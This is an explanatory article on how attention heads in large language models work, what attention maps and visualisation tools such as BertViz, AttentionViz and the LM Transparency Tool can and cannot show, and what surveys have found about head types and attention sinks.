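# Attention heads in large language models: specialisation, hierarchy and what attention visualisation can show

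## What an attention head computes and what an attention map shows

A large language model predicts the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. Almost all such models are transformers, a type of neural network that *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced for machine translation. The transformer's distinctive part is the attention head, a small unit that assigns weights to earlier positions in the text and carries information from them to the current position. Large models have thousands of heads. Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Pro, for example, has 70 layers of 128 heads each, or 8,960 in all (*MiMo-V2.6*, 2026).

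An attention map is the table of one head's weights on one text, usually drawn as a heatmap or as lines between words. Maps are easy to produce for any model whose internals are open, and they look informative. Vaswani and colleagues named more interpretable models as a possible side benefit of their attention-based design, and reported that many heads in their translation models seemed to follow the grammar and meaning of the sentence. To judge how much a map can explain, we need to go through the arithmetic that produces its weights.

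### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

The model first splits the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each one. In MiMo-V2.6-Pro, the list has 6,144 entries. Word order has to be supplied separately, which the original transformer did by adding a position-dependent vector to each token's vector. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer contains an attention block and a feed-forward block, which many papers call an MLP. The attention block holds the heads, which are the only components that move information between positions, while the feed-forward block works on each position separately.

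Each block adds its output to the vector it reads and passes the sum on. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call this running sum the residual stream. They describe it as a communication channel because it does no processing of its own and all layers exchange information through it. At any depth, the stream at a position is the token's original vector plus the outputs that earlier blocks added there. After the last layer, one more matrix turns the stream into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the scores become probabilities for the next token.

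Since everything enters by addition, the final scores also split into a sum, with one term for each head, one for each feed-forward block and one for the original token. In *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024) use this sum to measure how much a single head contributes directly to a given word's score. The measure leaves out indirect effects, and a head may matter mainly because a later layer uses its output. The analysis is more complicated for some recent models. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a residual stream several times the usual width, with learned matrices that mix its parallel parts from layer to layer, so a head's output does not simply stay where it was written.

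Models that generate text work from left to right, and each position can attend only to itself and earlier positions. This restriction is necessary because the model processes all positions of a training text at once and could otherwise copy the token it should be predicting. A causal mask enforces the restriction by setting the score of every later position to minus infinity, which gives those positions a weight of exactly zero.

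### The computation inside one head

An attention head at position *i* multiplies the residual stream vector $x_i$ by a learned matrix $W_Q$ to get a query, which represents the kind of information to look for at other positions and at *i* itself. For every position *j* that the head can read, it multiplies $x_j$ by $W_K$ to get a key, which is matched against the query, and by $W_V$ to get a value, which is the information the head copies from *j* if it attends there. Queries, keys and values are much shorter than the residual stream vectors. In the 2017 base Transformer, they had 64 entries, while the residual stream vectors had 512.

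The head then takes the dot product of its query with each key: it multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results, so that vectors pointing the same way get a high score. It divides each score by √*d*, where *d* is the number of entries in the query. A function called softmax raises *e* to the power of each score and divides by the total, which leaves weights between 0 and 1 that sum to 1. Finally the head adds up the values, each multiplied by its weight, and a fourth matrix, $W_O$, brings the result back to the width of the stream:

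$$a_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_{m \le i} \exp(q_i \cdot k_m/\sqrt{d})}, \qquad \text{output}_i = \Big(\sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, v_j\Big) W_O$$

All heads in a layer do this in parallel, and the layer adds their outputs to the stream.

Dividing by √*d* keeps the scores in a workable range. If the entries of the query and key are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance *d*, so with 64 entries a typical score has a magnitude of around 8. Scores that far apart would give nearly all the weight to one token. Vaswani and colleagues suspected that this stalls training, because the softmax then hardly responds to small changes in the scores. The survey *Attention Heads of Large Language Models* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2024) omits the factor from its formula, as do some other papers, although the models it covers do divide by √*d*.

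An attention head's computation has two separable parts. The score before scaling equals $x_i W_Q W_K^{\top} x_j^{\top}$, so the product $W_Q W_K^{\top}$, called the QK circuit, alone determines which positions the head attends to. The head carries over $x_j W_V W_O$ from position *j*, and the product $W_V W_O$ is called the OV circuit. Elhage and colleagues illustrate this separation by imagining two runs of a model that has only attention blocks, the first to record all its attention weights and the second with those weights frozen. The second run's output is a linear function of the tokens, because computing the attention weights is the model's only nonlinear step.

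Elhage and colleagues also found frequent errors in their one-layer models that follow from the split between the QK and OV circuits. Suppose a head in such a model has learned both "keep in mind" and "keep at bay". Its QK circuit makes "in" and "at" attend back to "keep", and its OV circuit then raises the probability of "mind" and "bay". But the OV circuit has no access to which word is attending, so the head must also raise the probability of "keep in bay" and "keep at mind".

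An attention map displays what the QK circuit produced. The OV circuit does not appear in it at all.

### Three tokens, worked through

Suppose the text so far is "The cat sat", and a head at "sat" has the scores 2, 1 and 0 for "The", "cat" and "sat", already divided by √*d*. The exponentials of these scores are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11. Dividing each exponential by this total gives the weights. This example uses invented numbers and values with two entries, where a real head has about a hundred, and it omits the output matrix.

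| Token read | Score | Weight | Value | Weight × value | Length of the product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The | 2 | 0.67 | (0.1, 0) | (0.07, 0) | 0.07 |
| cat | 1 | 0.24 | (2, 0) | (0.49, 0) | 0.49 |
| sat | 0 | 0.09 | (0, 1) | (0, 0.09) | 0.09 |

The output is the sum of the products, about (0.56, 0.09). The map shows the head attending mostly to "The", which gets two thirds of the weight. But "The" adds the shortest of the three vectors, about a seventh as long as the one "cat" adds. The map shows the weights accurately, but ranking the tokens' influence by those weights gives the wrong order.

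The true ranking depends partly on how one measures influence, and the length of the product is only one measure. Cunningham and Muça Cirone (2026), in *Contribution Weights*, multiply three factors: the attention weight, the size of the value relative to the output, and the cosine of the angle between them. The result is each token's share of the output, measured along the output's own direction. In the example, "The" supplies about 12 per cent, "cat" 86 and "sat" 3. "Sat" drops to last because its value lies almost at right angles to the output. Both measures put "cat" far ahead, and neither matches the attention map.

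### How far real maps mislead

The weights computed in the example, 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, form the row for "sat" in an attention map. The row for "cat" would have two entries, and the row for "The" would have a single entry of 1, because the first token can attend only to itself. Whether the map is misleading in practice depends on how much the values differ in trained models.

Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues checked this in *Attention is Not Only a Weight* (2020) using BERT, an older model that reads in both directions and fills in missing words. Across 992 sequences from Wikipedia, the length of the vector a head took from a token (after both the value and output matrices) varied fairly little, typically from 0.78 to 1.22 times the average. The distortion was concentrated in particular tokens, such as the separator that BERT places between passages. Heads give the separator a great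 deal of weight, but its weight and vector length had a rank correlation of −0.69, so higher weights tended to go with shorter vectors. For ordinary words the correlation was −0.06. BERT's attention maps are therefore most misleading where they show the highest weights.

In Llama-3.1-8B, a newer open text generator from Meta, Cunningham and Muça Cirone found that attention weight alone accounts for only 5.5 per cent of the variation in their measure of contribution. Much of the mismatch comes from attention sinks, positions such as the first token that draw large weights but contribute almost nothing. Without the first token the figure rises to 45 per cent, and a regression that multiplies weight by direction reaches 83. The two researchers defined the contribution measure themselves, so these percentages cannot show that it is the right one. A removal test gives better support. In four models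 of 7 to 8 billion parameters, the researchers ranked tokens by each measure, set the values of the top-ranked tokens to zero and recorded how much worse the model predicted text. Ranking by contribution was more reliable than ranking by raw attention at finding the tokens that mattered, at every removal rate they tried. They left the sinks out of this comparison.

*Attention Approximates Sparse Distributed Memory* (2021) points out that a weight of 0.1 on a value vector of length 20 contributes twice as much as a weight of 1.0 on one of length 1. It also reports training a small GPT-2 model with all value vectors scaled to equal length. In such a model, the attention weights would show the relative sizes of the contributions, but still not their directions.

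The labels on an attention map can also mislead. In a middle layer, a column marked "cat" refers to the residual stream at that position, which by then also holds information that earlier heads moved there from other words. A head that attends to "cat" may therefore be reading information about a sentence two pages back.

Several current models depart from the textbook head in ways that change what an entry in the attention map means. *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) follows OpenAI's open model gpt-oss in giving each head one extra learned score that belongs to no token. The exponential of that score is added to the softmax denominator, so a head can withhold attention altogether. With an extra score of 2 in the three-token example, the total rises from 11.11 to 18.50 and the weights become 0.40, 0.15 and 0.05, which add up to 0.60. *DeepSeek-V4* compresses the keys and values of several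 neighbouring tokens into one entry, so a weight on that entry applies to the whole group and cannot be divided among its tokens. In the model that *ZGCM-1* (2026) presents, a learned gate rescales the output of some heads after the weighted sum, and attention maps do not show this rescaling.

### Five meanings of "hierarchy"

Papers on attention heads often describe a hierarchy, but the term has at least five meanings in this literature, and readers can easily mistake evidence for one kind of hierarchy for evidence of another.

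Hierarchy by depth is the claim that early and late layers do different work. *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (2024) proposes four stages, based on experiments that delete a layer or swap two neighbouring ones. The model first joins word fragments, then builds up features of the text from context, then promotes candidates for the next token, and finally clears away noise. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) describes a similar progression, in which early layers rank frequent words highest as a kind of statistical guess and later layers replace them with words that fit. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025) is more cautious. Attention to the five preceding tokens falls with depth, but heads could be reading further back or only spreading their weight over more tokens. Its interventions indicate that later layers have very little effect on future predictions. Deleting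 a whole layer removes both its heads and its feed-forward block, so the evidence for the four stages does not yet show what the heads contribute.

In hierarchy by composition, a particular head in a later layer uses, in its query, key or value, something that a particular earlier head wrote into the residual stream. A single attention map cannot show this, because it records which positions a head attended to but not which earlier head wrote the information there.

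Other papers use "hierarchy" to mean that a few heads matter a great deal and most matter little. *Separating Syntax from Language* (2026) tests this in multilingual models by patching, which means copying one head's output from one run of the model into another. It measures each head's effect on the grammatical form of the next words and divides it by the average effect across heads. In Aya-Expanse and Llama 3, the strongest heads had three to five times the average effect. In mGPT, the effect was spread out, and the top head had about 1.4 times the average. The steepness of this kind of hierarchy seems to depend on the model.

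Some heads appear to track the hierarchy of language, in which words form phrases and phrases form sentences. Earlier work on GPT-2 identified four heads that consistently attend from a verb to its subject, and the attention map of such a head looks like a grammar diagram. *Do Syntax Heads Influence Model Behavior?* (2026) tests whether heads of this kind affect the model's grammar. Disrupting such heads changed syntactic predictions significantly more than disrupting random heads on only one of two measures. The study concludes that the information also reaches the prediction by other routes. One such route may be the feed-forward blocks, where *Hierarchical Frequency Tagging Probe (HFTP)* (2025) found neurons that respond to phrases, sentences or both in all six models it examined.

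Engineers also build some hierarchy into models. Attending to the whole text in every layer takes a lot of computation, so 60 of the 70 layers in MiMo-V2.6-Pro attend only to a window of 128 tokens, and the other 10 attend to the whole text. *ZGCM-1* has 27 local and 5 global layers, with a global layer after every five local ones. Not every model divides its layers this way. In *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), every layer after the first two attends both locally and globally, and "hierarchical" describes a procedure in which later layers search only the candidates that an earlier layer selected. Local layers can still relay information from distant text, because each layer passes what it gathered to the next. *Sliding-window beats linear attention* (2026) gives the reach as the window multiplied by the number of layers, so five local layers with 128-token windows can relay information across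 640 tokens. A local head's map is blank beyond its window whatever the text contains, so the blank does not show that distant words had no influence.

The published configuration lists the hierarchy by design, so nobody needs an attention map to find it. It is an open question whether attention maps, and the tools that draw them, can show the other four hierarchies at all. Whether they also show the reasoning behind a model's answer is a separate, harder question.

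## What attention visualisation tools display and where large models defeat them

The best-known attention visualisation tools date from 2019 to 2024, and their makers mostly demonstrated them on BERT and GPT-2, whose smaller versions have 144 heads each. People use them to find out where a head attends on a particular text, what it does across many texts, or which heads mattered for a particular prediction. Most assume a short input and a complete attention map for every head, and neither assumption holds for many current models.

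### One head on one text

*A Multiscale Visualization of Attention in the Transformer Model* (Vig, 2019) introduced BertViz, which has three displays. One of them, the head view, prints the text in two columns and draws lines from each token on the left to the tokens it attends to on the right, with heavier lines for larger weights. In GPT-2, it showed one head in which every word attends to the previous word, and others that link the items of a list or the parts of an acronym.

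The model view shows every head's attention pattern as a thumbnail in a grid, with one row per layer. It helps users find heads whose pattern has a known shape. In BERT, for instance, heads that connect two input sentences produce a cross-hatch, so someone studying how the model compares paraphrases can spot them.

The neuron view shows how the weights in the attention map are computed. For one chosen token, it displays the query, the keys, their entry-by-entry products and the resulting weights. Vig applied it to a GPT-2 head whose attention decreases with distance. The queries were nearly identical at every position except the first, so the head's attention pattern could hardly depend on the current word. A few entries of the query and key vectors accounted for most of the decrease. Vig suggested that altering these entries might make the head attend over longer or shorter distances, but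 did not test this.

None of the three displays includes the value vectors, which Vig left for future work. BertViz therefore shows the QK circuit in some detail but not the OV circuit. This limits what it can show about Vig's example of bias, in which GPT-2 continued "The doctor asked the nurse a question. She" as though "She" were the nurse. With "He" instead, it continued as though the doctor were speaking. In one head, "She" attended strongly to "nurse", while "He" attended more to "doctor". The map identifies a head worth investigating, but only an experiment on that head could establish whether it produces the biased continuation.

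CircuitsVis draws attention patterns in a programming notebook, usually from attention weights extracted with a second library, TransformerLens. Ferrando and colleagues describe TransformerLens as a reimplementation of popular models with hook points, places where a researcher can read or change a vector while the model runs. The pictures add little to what BertViz offers, but with the two libraries together, a user who notices a pattern can intervene on the head in the same notebook and see how the prediction changes.

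### One head on many texts

A head that links a verb to its object in one sentence may do something else in the next. *exBERT* (Hoover, Strobelt and Gehrmann, 2019) addressed this by adding a search function to the attention display. The user selects a token, and exBERT finds the 50 tokens with the most similar vectors in a grammatically labelled corpus. The user can also search by the output of chosen heads. This search compares the weighted sums of values that the heads produce, so it includes information that an attention map leaves out.

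The exBERT case study used BERT and a single book, *The Wizard of Oz*. Hoover and colleagues hid the word "escape" in a sentence about a girl running to a pub to escape the din of her city. At the first layer, the vector at the hidden position resembled those of punctuation and determiners, but by layer 6 it clearly resembled those of verbs. The heads of layer 5 already matched contexts with verbs, and 18 of their 50 closest matches involved attention to a verb's direct object. No single head picked out direct objects. Two heads together did, though they also picked out determiners.

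Another head looked purely positional because it attended to the next word in all 50 matches, but the matches also tended to share a part of speech, and many had a possessive such as "her" after a preposition. So a head can carry grammatical information even when its attention map looks purely positional. However, 50 matches from one novel are weak evidence of a head's general function, and similarity between outputs does not show that later layers use what the outputs share.

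Yeh, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *AttentionViz*, replaced the map with a scatterplot. For each head, AttentionViz computes the queries and keys of all tokens in 200 sentences and plots both as points in one space, so that a query lies near the keys it matches. Attention depends on dot products, though, and a high dot product does not guarantee a short distance. The tool therefore adjusts the vectors in two ways that leave every attention weight unchanged:

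$$\text{softmax}_j(q \cdot k_j) = \text{softmax}_j\big(q \cdot (k_j + v)\big), \qquad (c\,q)\cdot(k_j/c) = q \cdot k_j$$

Adding the same vector *v* to every key adds *q · v* to all of a query's scores. In the softmax, this multiplies every exponential and their sum by the same factor, which cancels, so the attention weights don't change. AttentionViz can therefore shift the keys to overlap the queries. Multiplying queries by *c* and dividing keys by *c* leaves the scores unchanged and brings queries and keys of very different lengths to a comparable scale. After both adjustments, the average rank correlation between query-key distance and dot product was −0.94 in BERT and −0.79 in GPT-2, where −1 would mean that a closer pair always has a higher score.

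In the plots, several BERT heads that attend to a neighbouring token form spirals, and heads in which tokens attend to themselves form tight clusters of matching queries and keys. Yeh and colleagues noticed that queries in GPT-2 were on average much shorter than keys. This gap hardly exists in BERT, and none of their interviewees could explain it.

In such a plot, a query can sit near a key that it could never have attended to, because the two may come from different sentences. In GPT-2, the key may also belong to a later word, which the causal mask hides. The plot therefore shows which tokens a head would match if one could attend to the other. It does not show what the head copies, because AttentionViz leaves out the value vectors.

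### The heads behind one prediction

Most heads contribute little to any given prediction, so a user who opens attention maps at random will mostly see heads that had little effect on it. *LM Transparency Tool* (Tufanov, Hambardzumyan and colleagues, 2024) starts from the predicted token and traces backwards. At each step, it estimates how much each attention link and feed-forward block added to the residual stream, and keeps only those above a threshold. The result is a graph of routes from the input to the prediction. Clicking on a link shows the heads most responsible for it, and clicking on a head shows the words it makes more or less likely.

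For a selected head, the tool draws a contribution map beside the attention map. The weights in each row of an attention map add up to 1 whether or not the head is doing anything useful, while the contributions in a row add up to the head's importance at that step, so an idle head's contribution map is almost blank. The contribution map also addresses the problem of attention sinks.

Tufanov and colleagues report that their method runs about 100 times as fast as patching, because it estimates every contribution from a single run, whereas patching reruns the model for each component it changes. The routes are still estimates, however. They identify large terms in a sum, and removing a large term may change little if another component compensates. They present the tool as a quick way to generate or check hypotheses, which seems appropriate. *InTraVisTo* (2025) combines a similar display of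 information flow with a way to insert altered vectors into the model, but its developers were still working on the causal analysis that would explain an output.

### Whether the tools help their users

Vig, Hoover and colleagues, and Tufanov and colleagues support their tools with worked examples or descriptions of use, and none reports a user study. Before building AttentionViz, however, Yeh and colleagues interviewed five machine-learning researchers, four of them doctoral students, about what they wanted from attention displays. After building it, they demonstrated the tool to four people, two of whom they had already interviewed, and asked for their reactions.

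The interviewees liked the grid of all heads best. One said that small visualisations are easy to program yourself but large-scale ones are much harder. Another worried that showing every head at once would overwhelm people. A third distrusted the projection methods, which distort distances when they flatten 64-entry vectors onto a screen, and asked, "How do I know if I can trust what I see?"

The study cannot show whether the plots lead people to correct conclusions. Seven people took part, everyone in the second round saw a guided demonstration, and the researchers did not compare the tool with another. They also did not ask anyone to find a fault whose location they already knew, which would have tested whether the conclusions were correct. The interviews establish only that a few specialists found the plots interesting and had sensible doubts.

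*OPRA-Vis* (Yoo, Seo and colleagues, 2025) offers an attention display to a different group of users, public-relations analysts who use Google's Gemma 7B to label opinions about organisations. The analysts wanted to judge whether the model's reasons for a label were sound, and the paper treats attention as crucial to understanding that reasoning. The system was evaluated with usability tests and expert feedback, and the two specialists who helped set its requirements later became coauthors. Usability ratings would not show whether the attention display is accurate, and a non-specialist has few ways to notice if it is inaccurate.

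### Upkeep and the models they load

BertViz's head and model views work with most models on Hugging Face, the main public library of open models, according to Gitpedia's *Bertviz*, a June 2026 copy of the project's documentation. They also accept attention weights from any other standard transformer if the user puts them in the same format. The neuron view works only with modified copies of BERT, GPT-2 and RoBERTa, because it needs queries and keys that Hugging Face's software does not return. *Towards Transparent AI* (Palikhe, Wang and colleagues, 2025) classifies BertViz as a method for models like BERT, which is too narrow, since Vig had already demonstrated it on GPT-2.

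BertViz's code changes rarely. Ecosyste.ms' *BertViz* lists an update in January 2026, and beam's *jessevig/bertviz*, a page that tracks software activity, rates the project stale after eight months without a commit.

The LM Transparency Tool comes set up for GPT-2, OPT and Llama 2, all released by 2023. Hugging Face's *llm-transparency-tool-demo* (2024) lists the online demonstration as running but shows no changes to its configuration folder after the initial one in February 2024. Users can add any model that TransformerLens supports. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues report in *circuit-tracer* (2025) that TransformerLens covers most common open designs, including Llama, Gemma and Qwen, but not less common ones. Someone has to reimplement each new design before the library can load it.

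Model size also limits these tools. Tufanov and colleagues tested models of up to 30 billion parameters on one machine. Hanna and colleagues used their own library on models of up to 14 billion parameters. It produces attribution graphs while holding the attention patterns fixed.

### How large the maps become

BERT-Large has 384 heads and so produces 384 maps for each input. MiMo-V2.6-Pro has 8,960 heads, so viewing each map for one second would take about two and a half hours per text. AttentionViz needed about three hours on a data-centre graphics processor to prepare one dataset for 144 heads. If that time grew in proportion to the number of heads, preparing the dataset for 8,960 heads would take more than a week.

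Long texts are a worse problem, because a map has one cell for every pair of tokens. Take a model with 32 layers of 32 heads, or 1,024 in all, as in Mistral-7B, and suppose that every head attends to the whole text. At 8,192 tokens, one map has 8,192² cells, or about 67 million. Each weight takes two bytes as a 16-bit number, so the complete set of maps takes

$$1{,}024 \times 8{,}192^2 \times 2 \text{ bytes} \approx 137 \text{ GB}.$$

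The model's parameters take only about 14 GB in the same format. A text of 131,072 tokens is 16 times as long, so its maps take 256 times the space.

| What one stores | 8,192 tokens | 131,072 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| One token's weights in all 1,024 heads | 17 MB | 268 MB |
| One head's map | 134 MB | 34 GB |
| The maps of one layer | 4.3 GB | 1.1 TB |
| The maps of all 1,024 heads | 137 GB | 35 TB |

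Skipping the cells hidden by the causal mask halves the figures in the last three rows of the table, but the longer text still needs 17.6 TB. More memory would not make the map readable, because at one pixel per cell, a single head's map of 131,072 tokens would fill about two thousand 4K screens.

BertViz reaches its limits far earlier. Its documentation says it is for shorter inputs and warns that long texts can disconnect the session on Google's free notebook service. It suggests displaying only a few layers, so the user must already know which layers to examine.

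### Why the model never stores its own maps

A simple implementation of attention writes the whole table of scores to the graphics processor's main memory, reads it back to apply the softmax, and reads it again to weight the values. Fused kernels, of which FlashAttention is the best known, combine these steps into one program. They load a block of queries, then work through the keys and values block by block in the chip's small, fast memory. For each query they keep only a running total of the exponentials and a running sum of the values weighted by those exponentials.

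The three-token example from earlier works as an illustration, with one token per block. "The" has a score of 2 and a value of (0.1, 0), so after the first step the total is 7.39 and the sum of values is (0.74, 0). "Cat" raises the total to 10.11 and the sum to (6.18, 0). "Sat" brings them to 11.11 and (6.18, 1). Dividing the sum by the total gives (0.56, 0.09), the same output as before. The weight of 0.67 on "The" never appeared, because the program did not know the total until it had finished with all three tokens. (Real kernels also rescale the running numbers so that large exponentials do not overflow.)

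The attention map is an intermediate result, so the model can run without storing it. During training, fused kernels recompute the weights block by block for the backward pass, which is faster than storing and reloading them. A visualisation tool must therefore either run a slower, unfused version of attention or recompute the weights from the queries and keys.

The recomputation is feasible. Each cell needs a dot product of two vectors, each with 128 entries in Mistral-7B. All 1,024 heads together need about 18 trillion operations at 8,192 tokens and 4,500 trillion at 131,072. A processor performing 100 trillion operations per second would take a fifth of a second for the shorter text and 45 seconds for the longer one, in addition to the run that produces the queries and keys. The main obstacle for the tools is storing and displaying the results.

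### Cheaper views of long texts

If the question concerns one token of the answer, one row per head is enough. For the longer text, these rows take up 268 MB (see the table), which an ordinary laptop can hold. Each row shows which positions its head read from at that token. It doesn't show how the information got to those positions, so tracing a chain of heads backwards requires more rows.

Some displays pool attention by sentence. For each pair of sentences, they might add up the weight that each token of the later sentence gives to the earlier one, then average over the later sentence's tokens. At 25 tokens per sentence, 131,072 tokens make about 5,200 sentences, and the 35 TB shrinks to 56 GB. Pooling suits heads that attend to a sentence throughout, but it nearly erases one-off lookups. If a head fetches a name from an early sentence, and only one of the later sentence's 25 tokens attends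 there, with its full weight, the pooled map records 0.04.

Another way is to keep only the largest weights. Storing the top 64 in each row, with their positions, would take about 52 GB for the longer text. Stream, a method from 2025, avoids computing most of the weights. It narrows down in steps which blocks of earlier text score highest for each query, and discards the rest. Such methods rely on the small weights being unimportant, but thousands of small weights can add up.

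### Designs with partial maps or none

The calculations so far assume that every head attends to the whole text, but many recent models reduce the memory or computation that attention needs, and their methods affect the maps differently. Grouped-query attention affects them least. *HydraHead* (Tan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the predominant design in modern models. Several heads in a layer share one set of keys and values, but each has its own queries. Each head also has its own softmax and so its own map, and maps within a group differ only because their queries differ. Latent attention saves memory by storing one compressed vector per token and deriving the keys and values from it. It also leaves a map for every head.

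Sliding-window heads save a great deal of space in a model such as MiMo-V2.6-Pro because their maps are blank outside a diagonal band. At 131,072 tokens with the causal mask, the maps for the windowed heads need about 0.26 TB, while those for the 1,280 heads in the ten global layers need 22 TB. If all the heads were global, the total would be 154 TB.

Sparse attention selects only some earlier positions for each query, so its maps have gaps that vary from row to row. The remaining weights are not comparable with those of a full map, because the softmax divides by a smaller total. If a selection step dropped "The" from the three-token example, the weight on "cat" would rise from 0.24 to 0.73, even though its score and value had not changed. The map also doesn't show why the selection step dropped a token.

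Linear attention has no softmax map at all. As Tan and colleagues explain, it replaces the comparison between tokens with a memory of fixed size that the model updates at each step, so the cost grows in proportion to the length of the text and not to its square. In the simplest version, each token adds the product of its key and value to a matrix, and a later query multiplies that matrix. Rearranging the sum gives

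$$\text{output}_i = q_i \sum_{j \le i} k_j^{\top} v_j = \sum_{j \le i} (q_i \cdot k_j)\, v_j ,$$

so the dot product $q_i \cdot k_j$ plays the part of an attention weight. One can put these numbers in a table and draw it, but they can be negative and they do not sum to 1. Newer versions let the memory fade, which multiplies each implied weight by all the fading factors between the two positions. Others partly erase old content when a similar key arrives, so the implied weight of a token also depends on the text in between. State-space layers, which carry a similar running memory, sometimes let each entry of the vector fade at its own rate. They then imply a separate table for every entry, possibly thousands per layer. Computing any of these tables also brings back the quadratic cost that the design was meant to avoid.

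Tan and colleagues report that most open hybrid models alternate full and linear attention by layer, whereas their design mixes the two within a layer. They first measured how much each head of an existing model contributed directly to the correct answer in a long-context retrieval task. In each layer, a few heads contributed substantially and many were nearly inactive. The important heads were mostly in deeper layers. Their design, built on Qwen3-1.7B, keeps full attention for the heads that matter for retrieval and uses linear attention for the rest. With full attention in one of every eight heads, it matched the long-context performance of a model with full attention in one of every four layers.

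These are the designers' own tests on a small model, and the selection may have excluded heads that matter for tasks other than retrieval. Seven eighths of the heads no longer have an ordinary attention map to visualise, and the remaining eighth were chosen for retrieval alone. Tan and colleagues also chose those heads by intervening on them rather than by looking at their maps.

Outsiders cannot visualise the attention in closed models, whatever their design. The owners sell access to the output, sometimes with the probabilities of a few tokens, but withhold the parameters and internal vectors. The companies can study their own models, and Tan and colleagues cite work on the internals of advanced models by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Everyone else has to generalise from open models, without knowing whether a closed model has softmax attention in every layer.

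### Which hierarchies a heatmap can display

Hierarchy by design is the easiest to see because a sliding window appears as a band, although a head that has learned to attend to nearby tokens can look much the same. Hierarchy by depth is partly visible. BertViz's model view lets a user compare the heads' patterns across layers, but it omits the feed-forward blocks, which do much of the computation in every stage.

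Heatmaps work best for showing the hierarchical structure of language. When a head attends from verbs to their subjects, a linguist can check its heatmap against the sentence. Even here, inspecting heads one by one would have missed the direct-object pattern in exBERT's example, because that pattern took two heads.

A heatmap does not show which heads are important, because every row of attention weights sums to 1 and a head that contributes little looks as active as any other. The contribution maps of Tufanov and colleagues estimate each head's importance for one prediction at a time.

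Composition, in which a later head uses what an earlier head wrote, is the hardest case. If one head writes at a position and a later head attends to that position, their attention maps don't show whether the later head reads the first head's output or something else stored there. Attention rollout, which multiplies the maps of successive layers, traces possible routes but does not resolve this ambiguity. One researcher interviewed by Yeh and colleagues wanted to see how the patterns of two heads connect. Showing this would require the heads' QK and OV matrices, or an experiment that changes the first head and measures the effect on the second.

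## Surveys of attention patterns across whole models

To find out what all the heads of a model do, researchers can record their attention weights on a large sample of text and sort the patterns into types, without changing the model. Surveys of this kind began with BERT in 2019, and a recent one classifies every head of Mistral-7B by where it attends.

### From BERT to catalogues of head types

Early surveys found that many BERT heads had recognisable patterns. *Attention Mechanisms in Neural Networks* (2026), a monograph summarising these surveys, lists positional heads, which attend to the next or previous token, and syntactic heads, which follow grammatical relations. It also lists semantic heads, which link words of related meaning, and delimiter heads, which attend to special tokens such as the separator between passages. Kobayashi and colleagues later found that BERT's separator receives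 high attention weights but contributes short vectors, so much of the delimiter heads' attention probably had little effect.

Researchers look for syntactic heads using sentences in which linguists have marked the grammatical links. For each head, they note which other word each word attends to most and count how often the two are linked. Sashida, Kojima and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing Redundant Syntax in Large Language Models through Multi-Hop Dependency Paths*, ran this test on BERT-large as a baseline for newer models. The best head for linking prepositions to their nouns found 89 per cent of the links. For links such as the one between "sat" and "chair" in "He sat on the chair", the best head found only 31 per cent.

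In a 2024 survey, Zheng and colleagues collected about forty named types of attention head from studies of models that generate text, and grouped them into four stages borrowed from theories of human problem solving. They left out BERT because they considered many conclusions about it outdated.

| Stage | What the heads supply | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge recalling | Facts and biases from training | Memory heads recall attributes of a person or thing; negative heads favour "no" in yes-or-no questions |
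| In-context identification | The structure, grammar and meaning of the prompt | Duplicate heads attend to repeated tokens; subword merge heads join word fragments |
| Latent reasoning | Conclusions from that material | Induction heads continue a repeated sequence; successor heads step from one ordinal to the next |
| Expression preparation | The form of the answer | Amplification heads strengthen the chosen option letter; coherence heads keep the answer in the user's language |

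Most of the types belong to the two middle stages. Zheng and colleagues attribute this to researchers' interest in how models use context, so the proportions are weak evidence of what heads do in general. The stages correspond only loosely to layer depth. For a 12-layer model such as GPT-2 Small, Zheng and colleagues place the stages roughly in order from the first layers to the last, but they note that models can return to an earlier stage in deeper layers. Three of the survey's four examples of knowledge-recalling heads are in the middle layers.

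A bigger limitation is that most of the labels come from a particular task. A "single letter head" is named for attending to one option in multiple-choice questions, which doesn't tell us what the head does when the model processes a novel. Finding that out requires a survey of ordinary text, where most attention goes to tokens that carry no useful information.

### Attention sinks

A head's attention weights must sum to 1, so it has to attend to something even when nothing in the text matches the query. If all the scores in a text of 2,048 tokens were equal, the head would average 2,048 values and add the result to the residual stream as noise. Trained models mostly avoid this with an attention sink, usually the first token. The sink's key scores well against almost any query, but its value adds almost nothing.

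Suppose, for example, that the sink scores 9.8 and the other 2,047 tokens each score 0. Since $e^{9.8}$ is about 18,000, the sink takes 90 per cent of the weight and the head adds very little to the stream. If one of the other tokens now scores 13, it takes 96 per cent and the sink drops to 4 per cent. A weaker match scoring 8 would get only 13 per cent. The sink therefore acts as a threshold that a match has to exceed before the head passes on much of the match's value.

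Oskin (2026), in *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models*, found that about 60 per cent of all attention weight in Mistral-7B goes to sinks. The proportion is lowest in layers 0 and 13, at 35 to 39 per cent, and highest in layer 2, at 84 per cent. The strongest sinks also have unusually long vectors in the residual stream. At layer 2, the vector at the first token was 614 times as long as the one at the median token, and the vector at the first newline was 712 times as long. Vectors at later newlines were of ordinary length.

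Oskin also tested whether heads gather information through the weight they give to sinks. Spreading a head's sink weight evenly over the last 64 tokens instead harmed the model's predictions more than switching the head off. This was true in layers 0 and 8, the only layers for which Oskin reports the comparison.

Researchers agree less on how sinks arise. *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (2026) traces them to particular components of GPT-2, but notes that other models have sinks despite lacking one or another of these components, so different architectures must produce them in different ways. *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (2026) makes a more general argument from tasks in which the model's behaviour depends on a trigger. In such tasks, a head must be able to do nothing when the trigger is absent, and softmax provides no direct way to do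 this.

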